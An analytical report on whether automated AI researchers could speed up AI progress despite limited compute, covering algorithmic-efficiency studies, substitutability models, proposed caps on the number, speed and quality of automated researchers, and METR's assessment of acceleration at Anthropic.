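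Gundlach and colleagues looked for this effect in the progress made between 2012 and 2023. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 over that period. Gundlach and colleagues removed or replaced the improvements in a small modern language model one at a time, and found that most of them cut compute by less than a factor of 2. All the improvements tested, together with the switch from an older design, cut it by a factor of 7.9, while multiplying the separate results would have predicted 21.7. Testing changes separately can mislead researchers too, because the gains overlap.

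They then trained models of different sizes to see which gains grew. The older design was the LSTM, which processes text one word at a time. The newer one was the Transformer, introduced in 2017 and now the basis of nearly all leading language models. At one level of performance the Transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold, and at a higher level it was 29-fold. For the other changes they tested, the gain hardly varied with size. Extrapolating to the scale of a notable 2023 model, they got these figures:

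| Source of the gain | Reduction in compute needed |
|---|---|
| From LSTM to early Transformer | 352-fold |
| From OpenAI's 2020 scaling rules to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7-fold |
| Everything else they included | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

The first two rows make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The whole decade's gain at small scale was below 100-fold, even with generous allowances for better data and other untested changes. The exact figures are uncertain, because a small error in the measured slopes becomes a large one after so much extrapolation, and a factor of 6.5 remains unexplained.

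Small tests of training data can mislead in the opposite direction. Patel and Han suspect that strict filtering helps small models most, since they have little room for useless text. A large model has more room and needs more text, so a filter that does well in a small test could do harm at full size. In their experiments, a broad collection called the Pile did worse than the much smaller one from 2019, but they expect the Pile to do better in large runs. Some model improvements also show no benefit in a small test because they prevent failures that occur only in large runs.

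Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute would make improvements harder to discover as well as to use. Their own experiment is partial evidence against this. Their largest model had only 29 million parameters, but by comparing several sizes they could see that the Transformer's advantage was growing. Measuring a trend teaches a researcher far more than a single small test does, and it takes more labor but only a little more compute. However, they already knew which design had won, and spent their effort on making that comparison fair. Measuring a trend at small scale would also have shown little difference between the two sets of scaling rules, which gave similar results there and diverged only at larger scale.

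The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about 77-fold at 2017 scale to at least 352-fold at 2023 scale, and most of that increase came from using more compute. If future gains also come mainly from scaling up existing methods, a labor cap will not stop them. But companies needed a great deal of engineering to make larger runs work at all. Patel and Han consider that engineering the main contribution of model research in those years, and a tight enough labor cap would have prevented much of that work.

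### How much compute past discoveries took

A more direct way to judge the need for large experiments is to count the compute used to make discoveries that companies adopted. Barnett took his 36 innovations from Meta's Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the models they were based on. For each innovation, he added up the compute used to train every model in the paper that introduced it, where the paper gave enough detail. About half of the innovations needed no more compute than training GPT-2, and a similar share needed no more than eight H100s.

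The totals leave out failed attempts, earlier research and later tests at larger scale, so the work took more compute than they show. But the researchers had no strong reason to economize and could probably have managed with less. Half of the innovations may also account for much more or much less than half of the progress, since a single change can matter more than all the others combined.

The Transformer, the most important change in the record, came from experiments that were small by today's standards but large for 2017. The experiments in the paper took about 4 × 10^19 operations on one machine, whose eight chips together had less than a tenth of the capacity of a single H100. Gundlach and colleagues use a trend in which the compute for notable models grows 4.1-fold a year and reaches 1.3 × 10^22 operations in 2023. That trend implies that a notable model in 2017 took about 3 × 10^18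 operations, so the Transformer experiments together used more than ten times as much. Someone who thinks discoveries need near-frontier experiments can therefore fairly cite the Transformer as an example.

The trend since then suggests the opposite. The compute used to develop Barnett's more demanding innovations grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% range 1.9 to 3.4), while the compute for notable models grew 4.1-fold. Relative to those models, the experiments behind adopted innovations shrank by almost 40% a year, or about 18-fold over six years. If useful experiments had to grow as fast as the largest models, the two rates should have been similar, so the difference is some of the best evidence that they don't have to. But it covers only the papers that introduced the ideas. Companies may have used far more compute to check the same ideas at full scale before relying on them.

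### The dispute over near-frontier experiments

Sceptics of a software intelligence explosion reply that small experiments are not the scarce input. What counts, in their view, is the number of near-frontier experiments, which the supply of hardware fixes. Whitfill and Wu write it as:

E = x × K_res / K_train

K_res is research compute and K_train is the compute for training the main model, so K_res/K_train is the number of full-size test runs a company could do with its research compute. The factor x, which is at least 1, measures how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller tests. If they can learn as much from a test a thousandth of the full size, x is 1,000. Faster code doesn't raise E, the input that made compute and labor look like strong complements in the regression.

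Davidson gives two replies in his Forethought note. First, x can rise, because researchers may learn to extrapolate from smaller and smaller fractions of a full run. Second, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past ten years, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen significantly. He argues that algorithmic progress should have slowed down if these experiments were the bottleneck, and that it did not.

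The historical reply is weaker than it looks, because research labor grew a great deal over the same ten years. More researchers could have made up for fewer large experiments, as long as the two were not perfect complements. To calculate how much with the CES formula, suppose that research labor grew 100-fold, that duplicated work reduced this to an effective tenfold increase, and that labor and near-frontier experiments had equal weights at the start. The table gives research effort at the end of the decade, as a multiple of its starting level, for two possible falls in the number of experiments. The last column gives the labor elasticity at the end.

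| Substitutability | Effort if experiments halved | Effort if experiments fell to a tenth | Labor elasticity at the end, if experiments halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0 (perfect complements) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| σ = 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| ρ = −0.4 | 1.5 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| ρ = −0.2 | 1.8 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| σ = 1 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.50 |

Ideas have probably become harder to find, so steady progress would have required research effort to rise. With half as many experiments, effort falls if σ is 0.5 or lower, so Davidson's reply succeeds against anyone who thinks σ is that low, but not against a more moderate sceptic. At ρ = −0.4, effort still rises by about half, and the labor elasticity of 0.23 is close to staff's share of combined spending on staff and research compute, which was a quarter or more in Epoch AI's breakdown of three companies. If the number of experiments fell to a tenth, effort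 doesn't rise in any row, and near-frontier experiments must be the wrong input.

So the reply depends on the size of the fall, for which Davidson gives no figure. He also counts experiments across the whole world, while the bottleneck, if there is one, affects each company separately. A company that uses 100 times as much compute for both its main model and its research can run as many near-frontier experiments as before. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI in 2024 imply that its other research and development used about nine times as much compute as its final training runs. That would have been enough for up to 900 experiments at 1% of the size of those runs, if OpenAI had used all of it that way.

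Growth in total compute also makes the history harder to interpret. It let companies run far more small experiments, so we would expect steady progress if small experiments are enough. But it also made old discoveries more valuable without any new research. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of Transformers that differ only in size. Their efficiency seems to improve by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise suggests that much of the measured progress may come from scaling up a handful of changes like the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. The rate of new discoveries could therefore have fallen while measured progress stayed steady, a possibility Davidson needs to rule out for the argument to hold.

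His other reply is stronger, because the experiments behind adopted innovations did shrink relative to the largest models. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. They point out that researchers can already extrapolate from very small runs and could plausibly get better at it, but that small experiments may become less informative as the largest models grow.

Whitfill and Wu note that x doesn't affect their conclusions as long as it stays fixed. But the effect of a labor cap depends heavily on whether automated researchers would raise x. In the moderate sceptic's case, with ρ = −0.4 and a labor elasticity of 0.23 today, the loose cap holds labor at 10 times today's level instead of 100. If x is fixed, this slows research by a factor of only 1.2. But if the extra researchers would also have learned to get the same information from tests a tenth of the size, the same cap slows research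 by a factor of ten, because it leaves the company with a tenth of the labor and, in effect, a tenth of the experiment compute it would otherwise have had.

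## Whether more, faster or better automated researchers replace compute

A labor cap could restrict the number of automated researchers, the speed at which each one works, or the quality of their research. Estimates of σ from economic data cover only changes in the number. Whitfill and Wu counted employees, and the manufacturing studies were about how factories replace workers with machines. No company has been able to hire people who think 30 times faster than its current staff, so spending data can't show how well that kind of labor would replace chips.

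### How number, speed and quality interact with scarce chips

If a company's chips are already busy around the clock, doubling the number of automated researchers may double the number of experiments they propose, but the company can't run any more than before. The extra copies also need chips to run on. They can still help by checking code before a run or by watching the run and stopping it early, but each additional copy has less of this work to do.

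AI companies could run far more automated researchers than the thousands of human researchers that leading companies employ. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about 10^13 tokens (the fragments of text that language models produce) per day. In one test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI's compute could support the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that OpenAI uses none of its inference compute to serve customers, and that expert-level systems would need no more compute to run than today's models.

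Faster automated researchers spend less time between experiments, so they gain more from concentrating compute on one team. Suppose a company has five teams, each with a fifth of the chips, and each team spends five days writing code and then five days running an experiment. If the company gives one team all the chips, and the experiment spreads perfectly across them, the run takes one day. The team's cycle falls from ten days to six, making it 1.7 times as fast, which is rarely worth stopping the other four teams. But if automated researchers write the code 100 times faster, the extra chips cut the cycle from just over five days to just over one, making the team almost five times as fast.

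Fast researchers therefore let a company move all its chips to whichever project looks most promising. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, part of the research behind the AI 2027 scenario, guess that this flexibility alone would make research 1.5 to 3 times as fast. But real experiments can't be split perfectly across chips. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, notes that some computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but shortening each experiment takes better technology, such as faster chips.

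Better researchers help a company learn more from each experiment. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that researchers who choose experiments N times as valuable make progress N times as fast, regardless of the rest of the process. If they are right, a chip shortage doesn't make good judgment less useful.

They also put numbers on all three. Someone who works 30 times faster has only a thirtieth as much compute per hour of their own working time. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that this would cut progress per working hour to 22% of its usual rate, and 30 × 0.22 is about 7. They then add the other changes one at a time:

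| Change | Effect on the speed of progress | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone works 30 times faster | × 7 | none given |
| There are 30 times as many researchers | × 3 | 1.5 to 6 |
| Everyone is as good as the best researcher | × 2.5 | 1.25 to 5 |
| The copies share the same blind spots | × 0.5 or so | about 0.3 to 0.95 |
| All of these together | × 26 | 8 to 139 |

Making automated researchers 30 times faster helps more than twice as much as having 30 times as many of them. The evidence behind the 22% is thin. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that a tenth of the compute would cut their progress to 60% of its normal rate. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, because researchers at leading companies need more compute, and then extrapolated to a thirtieth of the compute. The same poll gave a median speedup of only 18% from ten times more compute.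 Respondents thus expected less compute to slow them much more than extra compute would speed them up, which is consistent with labor and compute being complements, but the sample is too small to establish that.

### What five AI researchers expected

The scenario in Forethought's interviews combined the same 30-fold increases in number and speed, but the copies had the same skills as the employees they replaced. The copies also had their own compute, so running them took no chips away from experiments. Interviewees estimated how long it would take in this scenario to make the progress that normally takes three, ten or 30 years, though some chose other periods. The speedups in the third column are the normal time divided by the estimated time. The last four columns show how much faster interviewees thought each improvement would make the experimental part of a project, or the whole project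 in the case of better allocation.

| Interviewee | Speedup of one past project | Speedup of AI progress overall | No bugs | Better design | Smaller tests | Better allocation of staff and chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 (3 years), 2–2.5 (10 years), 3 (30 years) | 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.05 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 2–10 | 3.3 (5 years) | 1.5–2 | less than fixing bugs | more than fixing bugs | about the same as fixing bugs |
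| 3 | 8–11, possibly much more | 20 (60 years) | 2–5 | 2–4 | 10 | 10–100 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 (3 years), 2.5–3.3 (10 years) | 2–5 | 2–5 | "massively" faster | little effect |
| 5 | no estimate | 3 (3 years), 5–10 (10 years) | 1.05 | 1.1–1.15 | 1.15–1.2 | 1.05 |

The interviewees disagreed most about allocation, with estimates ranging from 5% to 100-fold. One view was that companies already use their chips about as well as they can, especially for large experiments. But one interviewee thought human companies lose a lot to poor communication and to teams doing work of doubtful value, and that a company of AI workers might solve both problems.

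They also disagreed about how much better anyone could get at choosing experiments. One said that many people are already excellent at it and that noise in the results limits further improvement. Another suspected that a few experiments produce most of the value, in which case picking more of them would help a great deal. This matters for a cap on quality because better researchers would add little if competent ones already choose nearly as well as possible.

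The estimates also differ on whether the speedup would last. Interviewee 4 expected the first three years' worth of progress to come ten times faster than usual, but their estimate for ten years' worth implies that the next seven would come only about twice as fast. Interviewee 1 expected the speedup to grow. One of the five argued that the easy improvements would run out without more compute. Another expected a breakthrough like the Transformer within three to ten years, and thought abundant labor would greatly speed up the exploratory research around it.

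The numbers are rough guesses. The lowest figures interviewee 3 gave for the four improvements multiply to make experiments 400 times faster, but the same interviewee's estimate for overall progress was 20 times faster. Interviewee 5's four figures multiply to 1.5 at most, yet the overall estimate was at least 3. The products needn't match the overall estimates, because the four improvements overlap and there are others, but it is hard to see a consistent model behind the numbers. Forethought found the five interviewees through its own professional contacts and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress.

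### What better researchers would add

Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best researcher rather than its median researcher. The median of the eight answers was 6.25 times. For research taste alone, which means skill at choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them, the median was 3.25 times.

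A real company already employs some of its best researchers, so it would gain less than 6.25-fold from raising everyone to their level. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume it would get half of that gain on a logarithmic scale, which is the 2.5 in their table (2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25). The halving is a judgment, and the real gain could be smaller if a few excellent people already choose the most important experiments for everyone else.

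Eight friends are a small and unrepresentative sample. But the comparison held the compute budget fixed, so anyone who thought compute determined nearly everything should have answered close to 1. The respondents worked where the large experiments happen, and their median answer was far from 1.

Kokotajlo and Lifland checked their total of 26 against Forethought's interviews. They took 5 as the typical answer, doubled it because about half of AI progress comes from training compute, and multiplied by 2.5 for quality to get 24 after rounding. They found the agreement surprising, but it is less impressive than it looks because both totals include the same factor of 2.5. Another of their methods multiplied separate guesses for each way better labor could help. It gave 417, which they set aside mainly because it felt too high.

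They then extrapolate beyond human ability, estimating that an AI system that exceeded the best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median would make progress about ten times as fast as the best researcher (3.25 × 3.25). Nobody has observed a researcher like that, and the interviewee who saw noise as the limit would expect much less. Developing good taste may also require compute, if researchers acquire it mainly by seeing how experiments turn out. A company short of chips would then improve its researchers' judgment more slowly.

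### The slow corporation

Greenblatt and Lifland (2025), in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, approach the question from the other direction, by asking what a company would lose with less labor. They compare three imaginary companies that use the same total amount of compute:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
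| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | median at a leading AI company | the usual mix | like the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute (H100-years) | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

The differences in time stand for differences in speed. Someone who thinks 50 times faster does 50 years of thinking in one year, while the chips run for only one year. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's total progress in at most a tenth of its year. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is about as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so they expect AutomatedCorp to make at least about ten times as much progress as NormalCorp. Their best guess is 20 times.

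Their figures allow for duplicated work. SlowCorp has a fifth as many people as NormalCorp, which they count as about a third as much labor. AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many, which they count as only 3.2 times as much. Including speed, SlowCorp has about 150 times less effective labor than NormalCorp, and AutomatedCorp has about 160 times more. Leaving out quality, the CES formula with equal weights gives:

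| Substitutability | SlowCorp's progress (NormalCorp = 1) | AutomatedCorp's progress (NormalCorp = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | 1/78 | 2.0 |
| ρ = −0.2 | 1/23 | 6.8 |
| σ = 1 | 1/12 | 13 |

A sceptic can therefore consistently believe that AutomatedCorp would be only twice as fast as NormalCorp, but should then expect SlowCorp to make almost no progress. Someone who thinks SlowCorp would make about a tenth as much progress as NormalCorp is assuming something close to a Cobb-Douglas production function, and should expect automation to produce a large speedup.

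One objection is that returns to labor may flatten just above today's level. If companies already balance their spending on chips and staff, a large cut in labor could hurt research much more than an equally large increase would help. Similarly, a farmer with 100 times less water would grow far less wheat, but 100 times more water on the same land would add hardly any.

Greenblatt and Lifland reply with two points that Greenblatt also made in the debate over the speed ceiling. The first is the enormous past growth in research compute. The second is the thought experiment about a company of slow aliens, who could argue that returns flatten just above their own level and would be badly wrong. Without experiments or a detailed understanding of what drives AI research, Greenblatt and Lifland see no reason to think our level is special.

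Davidson's answer that the aliens would have more chips than they could use applies here too. It makes it more likely that we gain less from extra labor than the aliens would, but it doesn't show that our gains are about to disappear.

A commenter on the post raised the more damaging objection that SlowCorp would have 625,000 H100s per researcher, while today's research methods suit a very different ratio. A company that had always been so short of labor would have developed training runs that finish in a day and automated much more of its testing. So part of SlowCorp's handicap comes from the sudden change. AutomatedCorp would have no matching advantage, so the guess about SlowCorp probably overstates what automation would add. Greenblatt and Lifland accept that a single week would be especially hard on human staff, and suggest imagining two weeks instead.

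### When coordination becomes the limit

Even with unlimited chips, a company might be unable to use more researchers. One of Forethought's interviewees warned that AI copies could create work for each other, for instance by reviewing each other's code, until adding engineers slowed a project down. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argues that standard growth models leave out this limit. They include a penalty for parallel work, but every doubling of researchers still speeds up progress by the same percentage, however many there already are. In such a model, enough researchers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes, which leaves no time to install and test an improvement.

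Trammell therefore adds another input, parallelization technology, meaning the tools and methods for dividing up research, coordinating it and combining the results. One example is Anthropic's agent teams, which let many AI agents work on one project. Useful research effort is then the smaller of what the researchers could supply and what the company can coordinate. If a company could coordinate only 100,000 automated researchers, a cap of a million would have no effect, even with no shortage of chips.

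The limit can rise as research continues. Trammell distinguishes three cases after full automation, assuming that AI research would otherwise accelerate explosively:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the explosion happens as the standard models predict.
- If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than the technology the researchers are working on, the explosion still happens, but more slowly.
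- If it improves only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but progress does not keep accelerating.

AI systems may be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with everything an existing copy knows, and they can share code and experiment logs without months of training. Trammell expects this to cause a large one-time jump in the number of researchers a company can use, after which the limit would rise more gradually. He thinks a lack of researchers has usually been the bigger problem, so the limit is hard to estimate from historical data. He suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time.

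The quality of automated researchers could keep rising after adding more of them stops helping, because a more intelligent researcher doesn't need more colleagues. Diversity also matters, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He thinks companies could eventually train AI teams to be more diverse than human ones. A rule that limited the number of copies but not the variety of models would still allow this.

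### Which cap loses the most force

The CES formula can show how a shortage of chips changes the effect of each kind of cap. In this example, a company without a cap would have 30 times as many researchers as today, each working 30 times faster. Their better taste would make each experiment 1.8 times as valuable, which is the survey's 3.25 after the same halving. To account for duplicated work, the example treats 50 times as many researchers as worth about five times the speed, the harshest penalty in the discussion under Greenblatt and Lifland's post. Experiment compute stays fixed, and the weights are equal. Each row shows how many times slower progress would be if a cap held the researchers' number, speed or taste at today's level and left the other two free.

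| What the cap holds at today's level | σ = 0.5 | ρ = −0.2 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1.02 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Speed | 1.2 | 3.3 | 5.5 | 18 |
| Taste | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

A cap on the number of automated researchers loses the most effect when compute is scarce. At σ = 0.5, it slows progress by only about 2%. Even that is probably an overestimate, because the chips that would have run the extra copies could run experiments instead. A company could also avoid the cap by running fewer copies faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that chips running 200,000 copies could do the work of 50,000 agents that each finish tasks 30 times faster than the best human researchers.

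A cap on speed also has little effect when labor and compute are strong complements, but it has a large one at ρ = −0.2, the lowest value Davidson considers plausible. The caps on number and speed also reinforce each other. Holding both at today's level would slow progress by a factor of about 2 at σ = 0.5 and 11 under Cobb-Douglas.

The taste row is constant because the calculation assumes that taste multiplies the value of every experiment. That assumption is reasonable for choosing better experiments, but other kinds of quality, such as writing code with fewer bugs, act more like extra labor and would lose value as chips became scarce. The 1.8 is also too high if noisy results leave little room for choosing better experiments.

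A practical way to limit the quality of automated researchers is to let AI systems write code and run experiments but have people choose the experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that systems better than any human at coding would make software progress about 5 times as fast, and that systems matching the best researchers at everything would make it about 25 times as fast. If those guesses are right, having people choose the experiments would slow progress by up to a factor of 5.

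As the models' taste in experiments improved, such a rule could eventually determine whether progress keeps accelerating. In the fastest simulations behind *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), better taste is usually enough to keep AI progress accelerating, even without further improvement in coding or extra chips. A cap on the number of researchers would not stop this, because each generation of models could still choose better experiments than the last.

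## What the acceleration at AI companies shows

Most estimates of what abundant research labor would add come from people imagining a company that has it. By autumn 2026, Anthropic partly had it, since Claude was helping with nearly all of its research. If a fixed supply of experiments strictly limited progress, Anthropic should not have been moving much faster than before. METR's November assessment found that it probably was moving much faster, though only part of the evidence is public.

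### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time staff, worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

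METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Alternative analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Adding models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which could make the later rise look steeper, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

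The estimate relies on models that outsiders have never used. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone looking only at public models could still argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. Recent internal models make that argument hard to defend, and they raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

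Anthropic had given a lower figure in its August risk report. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic described the speedup from AI as significant but less than twofold in the public version, while in the private version it put the central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

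Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. Progress must be twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the cause must plausibly be AI rather than extra compute or other inputs. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic has crossed this threshold. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on November 10 that it had met the threshold, but it based this on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it has observed from current models.

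### How much METR attributes to AI

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but says it is substantially uncertain about this. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. It also thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, when progress first sped up.

People were still closely involved. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers had seen "signs of life". A rule against fully autonomous research would therefore probably have prevented little of the acceleration, but a rule against AI assistance could have prevented a lot of it.

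METR also saw no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next twelve months. This is probably the most important finding for a labor cap, but it has two possible explanations. Researchers may be able to make progress without many more chips, or Anthropic may expect to give them all the chips they need. In both cases extra labor would be useful during those twelve months, which counts against the claim that a labor cap would be irrelevant now. But only the first implies that extra labor would remain useful if the chip supply stopped growing.

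Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR saw but could not publish estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures and details of forecasts. Much of this material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. Midway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divides its compute between capability and safety work, before METR had reached any conclusion.

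### From twice the progress to ten times the labor

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have increased research labor by much more than a factor of two. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see its unredacted version, estimates how much more in three steps.

The first step is to separate software progress (better algorithms) from growth in training compute. Suppose each contributed half of the old rate of progress. If training compute keeps growing as before, its half stays the same, and software progress has to triple for the total to double (0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2). If software contributed two thirds, software progress has to become 2.5 times as fast. Cotra thinks 2.5 to 3 is reasonable, but uses 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

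The second step is to estimate how much labor the faster software progress would require. Under a Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights, and with experiment compute growing no faster than before, the rate of software progress is proportional to the square root of labor. Making progress two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much labor.

The third step accounts for diminishing returns. Before AI contributed much, staff and compute grew just fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding improvements. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, but Anthropic's human workforce is still growing at roughly its old rate, so AI has to make up a growing shortfall. Cotra estimates, with wide uncertainty, that after several months of this the necessary increase in labor is about tenfold.

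Ten times the labor here means that every researcher gets ten days of work done in a day. This differs from having ten times the staff, because ten people get in each other's way. Greenblatt calls this measure serial labor acceleration. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he explains that at an acceleration of four, a company would be equally happy to keep its AI systems or to lose them and have its technical staff do everything, including meetings, four times as fast.

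Cotra's second step depends heavily on substitutability. The next table repeats it with the CES formula and equal weights, leaving out diminishing returns.

| σ | ρ | Labor needed for software progress 2 times as fast | Labor needed for software progress 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | unlimited | impossible |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 5.2 times | 22 times |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 4.5 times | 12 times |
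| 1 | 0 | 4 times | 9 times |
| 2.58 | 0.612 | 3.2 times | 5.8 times |

At σ = 0.5, extra labor alone can at most double the speed of software progress, so it could not have made progress 2.5 times as fast. If compute and labor are such strong complements, either the acceleration is smaller than METR's central estimate or Anthropic's experiment compute also grew faster than before.

Cotra finds some support for the tenfold figure in informal reports from Anthropic staff, who put the benefit of internal models at about 12 times. But this match does little to narrow down σ. Twelve times the labor would make software progress 1.8 times as fast at σ = 0.5, 2.6 times at ρ = −0.4 and 3.5 times under Cobb-Douglas. All three results fit METR's expectations, since METR would not be surprised by overall progress 1.3 to 3 times as fast as before, which means software progress 1.6 to 5 times as fast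 if software used to contribute half of the total.

### Whether extra experiment compute shares the credit

Cotra's calculation assumes that only labor departed from its previous trend. Tadepalli disputes this, arguing that if AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas ready to test, and a sensible company gives them more chips for testing. Some of the progress that METR attributes to AI would then come from the added research compute.

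Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula, with exponents of 0.55 on labor and 0.45 on research compute. A company gains by adding research compute until the last chip brings in only as much as it costs. In the formula, the value of one more chip depends on the ratio of labor to compute. If AI makes the staff twice as productive, each chip becomes more valuable, and its value returns to the old level only when the company has twice as much research compute. Compute therefore grows by the same factor as labor, and their contributions to the acceleration are proportional to their exponents, 55 to 45. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, attributes 44 percentage points of METR's 80% to AI and 36 to compute. The remaining 20% of the acceleration is unexplained.

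METR's confidence about training compute does not rule out that Anthropic expanded its experiments, because it could have done so without making its main training runs grow any faster. Several of METR's interviewees described something like this. One said that people could now "spam 10 ideas" and see which worked, and another said that ideas and compute were now the only bottlenecks, no longer code. Tadepalli likewise takes METR's finding about experiment compute as a sign that Anthropic can add research compute when it needs more.

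The weakest assumption is that an extra chip always costs the same. Anthropic has to outbid other companies for chips or take them from customers and training runs, so each additional chip may cost more than the last. If it does, Anthropic would add less research compute, and AI would account for more of the acceleration. The next table shows how much more, using the same exponents.

| Increase in the cost of an extra chip when research compute doubles | AI's share of what AI and compute add together | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
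|---|---|---|
| none | 55% | 44% |
| 1.3 times | 67% | 54% |
| 2 times | 78% | 62% |
| 2.5 times | 81% | 64% |

Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the combined contribution from AI and compute reaches 80% only if the cost rises about 2.5 times with each doubling. Even then, AI would account for only about 64% of the total acceleration, because a fifth of it remains unexplained. If labor and compute are complements, as the interviews suggest, the company has a stronger reason to add chips, and AI's share of the combined contribution stays below 75% even when the cost rises fourfold with each doubling.

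The result would also be weaker if Anthropic had been slow to reallocate its chips. But AI would get 80% of the joint credit only if the company had made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a year, and Tadepalli says he would be "shocked" if leading companies did not think about chip allocation constantly. Different exponents could also support METR's figure, but labor's exponent would have to be about 0.9, which is hard to reconcile with companies spending more on research compute than on staff.

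Tadepalli infers the extra compute from what a sensible company would do, and data on total spending only modestly support the inference. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Given Epoch AI's estimate of $6.8 billion for 2025, spending grew about fourfold a year until 2025 and nearly fivefold a year since, which put it perhaps a fifth above its old trend. In Tadepalli's model, if software progress is 2.5 times as fast as before, research compute would have to be about double its old trend to explain METR's 80%. Anthropic could have reached that level only by moving many chips to experiments from serving customers or from its main training runs. It may have done so, but paid use also boomed in 2026.

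Some of the new research compute may be supplying labor rather than running experiments. If Anthropic doubled its research compute and gave most of the increase to coding agents, that share should count as labor. Neither METR nor Anthropic has published how research compute is divided between agents and experiments.

### What the dispute means for a labor cap

If Tadepalli is right, Anthropic's staff have gained much less from AI than Cotra thinks. When labor and compute both grow by the same factor, the pace of software progress grows by that factor too. Making software progress two to three times as fast then takes only two to three times as much labor, rather than four to nine times as much.

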